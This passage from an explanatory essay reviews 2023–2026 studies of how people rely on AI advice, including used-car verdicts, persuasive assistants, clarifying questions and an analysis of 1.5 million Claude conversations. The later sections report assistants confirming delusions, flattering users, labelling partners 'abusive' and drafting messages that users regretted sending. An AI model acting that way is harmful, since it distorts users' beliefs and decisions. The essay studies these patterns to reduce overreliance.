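The flag still gave respondents the model's conclusion about the man. Some researchers have proposed aids that don't give a conclusion. Tim Miller's "evaluative AI" (2023), for example, would present the evidence for and against each option and leave the person to weigh it. This is close to a very detailed status display. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) summarises Miller's view as treating an explanation as evidence for a person to weigh, not as support for a conclusion the system has already reached.

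According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), Miller treats an explanation as evidence for a person to weigh rather than as support for a conclusion the system has already reached. An explanation of this kind is close to a very detailed status display.

Danry and colleagues (2023) proposed that AI systems phrase their explanations as questions instead of statements. People judged the logic of claims more accurately with these questions than with ordinary causal explanations. Such a question directs the person's attention without supplying the answer. It resembles advice on how to decide, which had no obvious equivalent among the cockpit displays.

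Both ideas rely on people doing more of the work, which can fail. The Utrecht anaesthetists had an accurate enough description of the risk but found it hard to turn into a decision during an operation. Cognitive forcing, a group of techniques that make it harder to accept advice without thinking, reduces overreliance but similarly requires more effort, as Mishra and colleagues mention.

Showing people intermediate findings hasn't reliably solved the problem either. In one earlier study that Mishra and colleagues describe, people who saw the concepts behind a model's prediction agreed with the model more but were no more accurate. In a more promising design, people gave their own opinion on each aspect of a decision and then discussed the points of disagreement with the system. They relied on the system more appropriately than people given conventional explanations, perhaps because they had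 to form a view before they could defer to it.

### Adding evidence to a verdict

A less drastic option is to keep the recommendation and show more of its basis. Mishra and colleagues tested this with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each person judged whether the asking prices in 16 real listings were reasonable or too high.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times: once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. Every participant saw the overall verdict from the third assessment. Some also saw the separate verdicts on the photographs and specifications, some a written explanation, and some both. Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, judged against the opinion of three car experts.

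| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Followed the verdict when it was right | Overrode the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| Overall verdict and explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, each with an explanation | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

People with the fullest display made more correct decisions, but they were hardly better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. People shown only the overall verdict followed right verdicts about 12 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and with the fullest display the gap was about 13 points. People with the fullest display followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and their results improved because it was usually right. That general increase accounts for about 4.6 points of the 5.1-point gain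 in correct decisions.

Whether this counts as more appropriate reliance depends on the measure. Mishra and colleagues count every correct final decision as appropriate, and by that measure appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) cites a stricter definition, which requires people to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By that definition, reliance barely improved. The paper's review of 22 studies gives little reason to expect an easy remedy. Attempts to improve appropriate reliance had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six.

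Following the AI more often still helped participants in this task. A participant who followed every verdict would have been right 75% of the time, and no group came close to that. At the published rates, people do better with the fullest display than with the bare verdict whenever the AI is right more than about 47% of the time. This break-even point is much lower than in the icing simulator because the harm from following a wrong verdict here was no greater than the benefit from following a right one. A buyer who overpays by thousands because of one bad verdict might need a much more reliable AI.

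### When agreement looks like proof

Mishra and colleagues also made the overall verdict equally accurate whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement gave no information about accuracy. Participants still treated agreement as reassurance. When the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed, showing them raised the rate at which people followed correct overall verdicts from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the rate at which they caught wrong ones from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the separate verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

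People can mistake two outputs of one system for two independent opinions, which may help explain why adding a diagnosis to an icing command offers limited protection. The same confusion can arise with the car verdicts. They came from separate assessments, but the same model made them all, so they could share its errors.

Agreement between verdicts will sometimes be informative in real systems, and relying on it would then make sense. The participants also received no feedback, so they could not learn that agreement was uninformative in this study. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling people what the conflict implies about reliability.

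The experiment can't show whether describing is safer than directing. Every participant saw a verdict, and the decision they made was a judgement about the car's price, so "overpriced" was both a description and the recommended answer. To compare the two forms, an experiment would need a further decision, such as whether to buy the car. It could then test "this car is overpriced" against "don't buy this car".

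### Conversation and feedback

An assistant can also argue for its advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people difficult two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability. Participants answered alone, discussed some of the questions with an AI assistant, and then answered those questions again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, so they could make it always right, always wrong or right half the time.

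In one experiment, some participants saw only a hint, such as "The correct answer is: A", while others had a conversation. Conversations were substantially more persuasive. Both recommended an answer, so the comparison tests the effect of adding arguments, not of removing a recommendation. Arguments give people something to check, but they also make an assistant more convincing when it is wrong. Correct answers were more persuasive than wrong ones only in conversations, and only when participants had been very confident in their original answer.

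People needed feedback to learn which assistant to trust. When they found out the correct answer after each conversation, a previously reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a previously unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Jones and colleagues conclude that the two assistants were equally persuasive in that case, even though the unreliable one had been wrong throughout several earlier conversations.

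The students in the life-support experiment became more careful after seeing their aid fail once, which fits this result. But failures may be harder to notice in everyday advice than in a cockpit. A pilot who follows the wrong icing message soon feels the stall get worse, while someone who follows bad career advice may not discover the mistake for years, and may never learn what would have happened otherwise.

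Jones and colleagues deliberately chose questions that people found hard. In a preliminary test, students answered 47% correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Participants therefore had little knowledge they could use to challenge the assistant. They might resist bad advice better on subjects they know well.

### Questions before an answer

The value-judgement argument is a reason for an assistant to find out what matters to a user before it recommends anything. Assistants increasingly do this by asking clarifying questions. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied how such questions affect the way people check the answer that follows.

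In one study, 180 people worked on everyday decisions, such as planning a trip or choosing a smart lock. Each task had three firm requirements, such as having the lock installed within a week. Half of the participants received a plan immediately. The others first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would install the lock themselves, and then received a plan that followed their answers. Each participant saw one plan that met every requirement and two that each broke one. A faulty plan might recommend a lock that the participant could install without help but that would take two weeks to arrive.

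| | No questions first | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing the plan | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |

The results were much like those of the used-car experiment. People who had answered questions accepted more plans, both correct and faulty, and the gap between the two acceptance rates barely changed, from 22 to 24 points. They felt that the assistant understood them better and saw less need to double-check its plans, but didn't report trusting it significantly more.

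Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because participants who answered no questions received plans with randomly chosen preferences and so had more reason to ask for changes. Requests for changes based on preference fell from 19% of plans to 11% when the assistant asked questions first. But a better match to someone's preferences does not justify accepting a plan that breaks a firm requirement.

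People who had answered questions were also more likely to accept a plan unchanged when the error was in a part of the task that a question had covered (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the decision feel settled. Alternatively, a paragraph that matches a person's stated preference may look right at a glance. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the questions and the personalised answers came together.

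Participants accepted 24% of the faulty paragraphs when they later said they had noticed the error, and 92% when they said they hadn't. As in the life-support experiment, most of the people who followed wrong advice seem to have missed the problem rather than seen it and deferred to the machine. However, participants gave these reports after the researchers had explained the errors, so some may have misremembered.

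Danry and colleagues used questions that prompted people to reason about a claim, whereas these questions were about what people wanted. Both kinds make an assistant seem less directive, but only the first encourages checking. Zheng and colleagues propose using both, with the assistant asking about preferences before it answers and then asking the user to compare the plan with the requirements.

### When a description is hard to check

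A small pilot for the same study raises a problem for descriptive advice. Zheng and colleagues gave 21 people one plan that broke a requirement and another that misreported a fact from its sources. Six people found the broken requirement, but only one found the false fact. Participants could find the broken requirement by checking the plan against the task description in front of them, but they had to consult the source to find the false fact.

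A pilot can check a status message against the feel of the controls and the look of the wings, but someone who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar law or illness may have no evidence except the assistant's answer. A false description can then be harder to catch than a bad recommendation, because the person at least knows what they want the recommendation to achieve.

Links to sources may help people reject wrong answers from language models. According to Zheng and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that sources had this effect, while explanations increased reliance. Hedged wording can reduce reliance. First-person statements of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", serve the same purpose as a confidence display in a cockpit, and likewise help only if the uncertainty is accurate.

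The used-car, conversation and clarifying-question experiments gave every participant a recommendation, so none of them can show whether a current assistant would do less harm by describing a situation than by telling the user what to do.

### Advice in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful patterns of advice in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team used language models to rate the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

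The study defines people as disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. Transcripts rarely reveal a user's values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. An assistant creates the potential for false beliefs when it confirms a delusion. The potential for inauthentic value judgements arises when a user lets the assistant decide what is right and wrong, and the potential for acting against one's values arises when a user hands over decisions and actions that depend on those values.

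Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant could seriously distort a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software development.

Two of the patterns that Sharma and colleagues identified correspond to commands. "Prescriptive advice" directs users towards a course of action instead of helping them clarify their own values, and "direct commands" use imperative language. Assistants distorted value judgements most often by judging people's characters, and second most often by giving prescriptive advice. The most common way of taking over a user's actions was to write a complete script, such as a message to a partner, which the user appeared to send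 unchanged; direct commands were less common.

The character judgements work much like the "Stall, stall" warning, which describes a condition but prompts an action. An assistant that calls a user's partner "abusive" or "narcissistic" makes staying look foolish without telling the user to leave. Removing "you must leave" from the answer would do little to protect a user who had accepted a false account of the relationship. Sharma and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2025), in which people who had talked to a flattering AI about a real conflict became less willing to repair the relationship.

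The scripts are more like the manoeuvres that software had already entered for the drone pilots. A finished message also makes the advice easier to accept than to change, however the assistant introduces it.

### What transcripts can't show

Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600, users appeared to have acted against their own values on the assistant's advice. Some had sent messages the assistant had drafted, then regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me". In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

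These figures are probably too low, as Sharma and colleagues say, because they depend on what users reveal in a single conversation. Someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so, and someone who still believes a falsehood won't report regretting it. The study also can't show how much harm the assistant caused, because it had no comparison group whose assistant described the options without recommending one. Users usually asked for direction, with questions such as "what should I do?", and some might have made the same decision after asking a friend or without asking anyone.

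A randomised trial could make that comparison. Sharma and colleagues mention two trials of sustained conversation with AI that found no clear long-term benefits to psychological health or well-being. The title of one, by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), reports that people "readily follow personal advice from AI". That supports the concern about influence, but the lack of clear benefits isn't evidence that the conversations caused harm.

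### What users reward

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. This was true of all three kinds of disempowerment.

Users gave lower ratings when they appeared to have acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own. This is partly because the researchers often identified such cases from expressions of regret. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs gave higher ratings than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

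These ratings don't show that users prefer commands to descriptions, because they apply to whole conversations. People who ask an assistant to settle a personal question may also be easier to please than people who ask it to fix a program, although the pattern held across subjects. High ratings don't show that the advice was good, either. The drone pilots' opinions were a poor guide to how well they flew, and a user who rates advice before acting on it has even less evidence to judge it by.

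Ratings could still influence how assistants give advice, because developers use people's preferences in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which of several responses people will favour, on 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the responses it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering ones. This suggests that ordinary preference training neither strongly encourages disempowering answers nor corrects them.

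The test also showed that polite wording can obscure what an answer does. A language model judged which responses were disempowering, and it sometimes classified two responses with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". The phrase may remind some users that they can refuse. But "send this message tonight" is still a command with that phrase added, and the user has no more information with which to judge it.

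Developers face the same difficulty when they write rules for their assistants. Companies now often train models partly on examples generated from written principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. This lets them specify advice that differs from what users rate most highly. But a rule about respecting users' decisions will change little if a model can satisfy it by adding a polite phrase to the same instruction. To test such a rule, developers would have to measure what users do after getting the advice, including when the advice is wrong.
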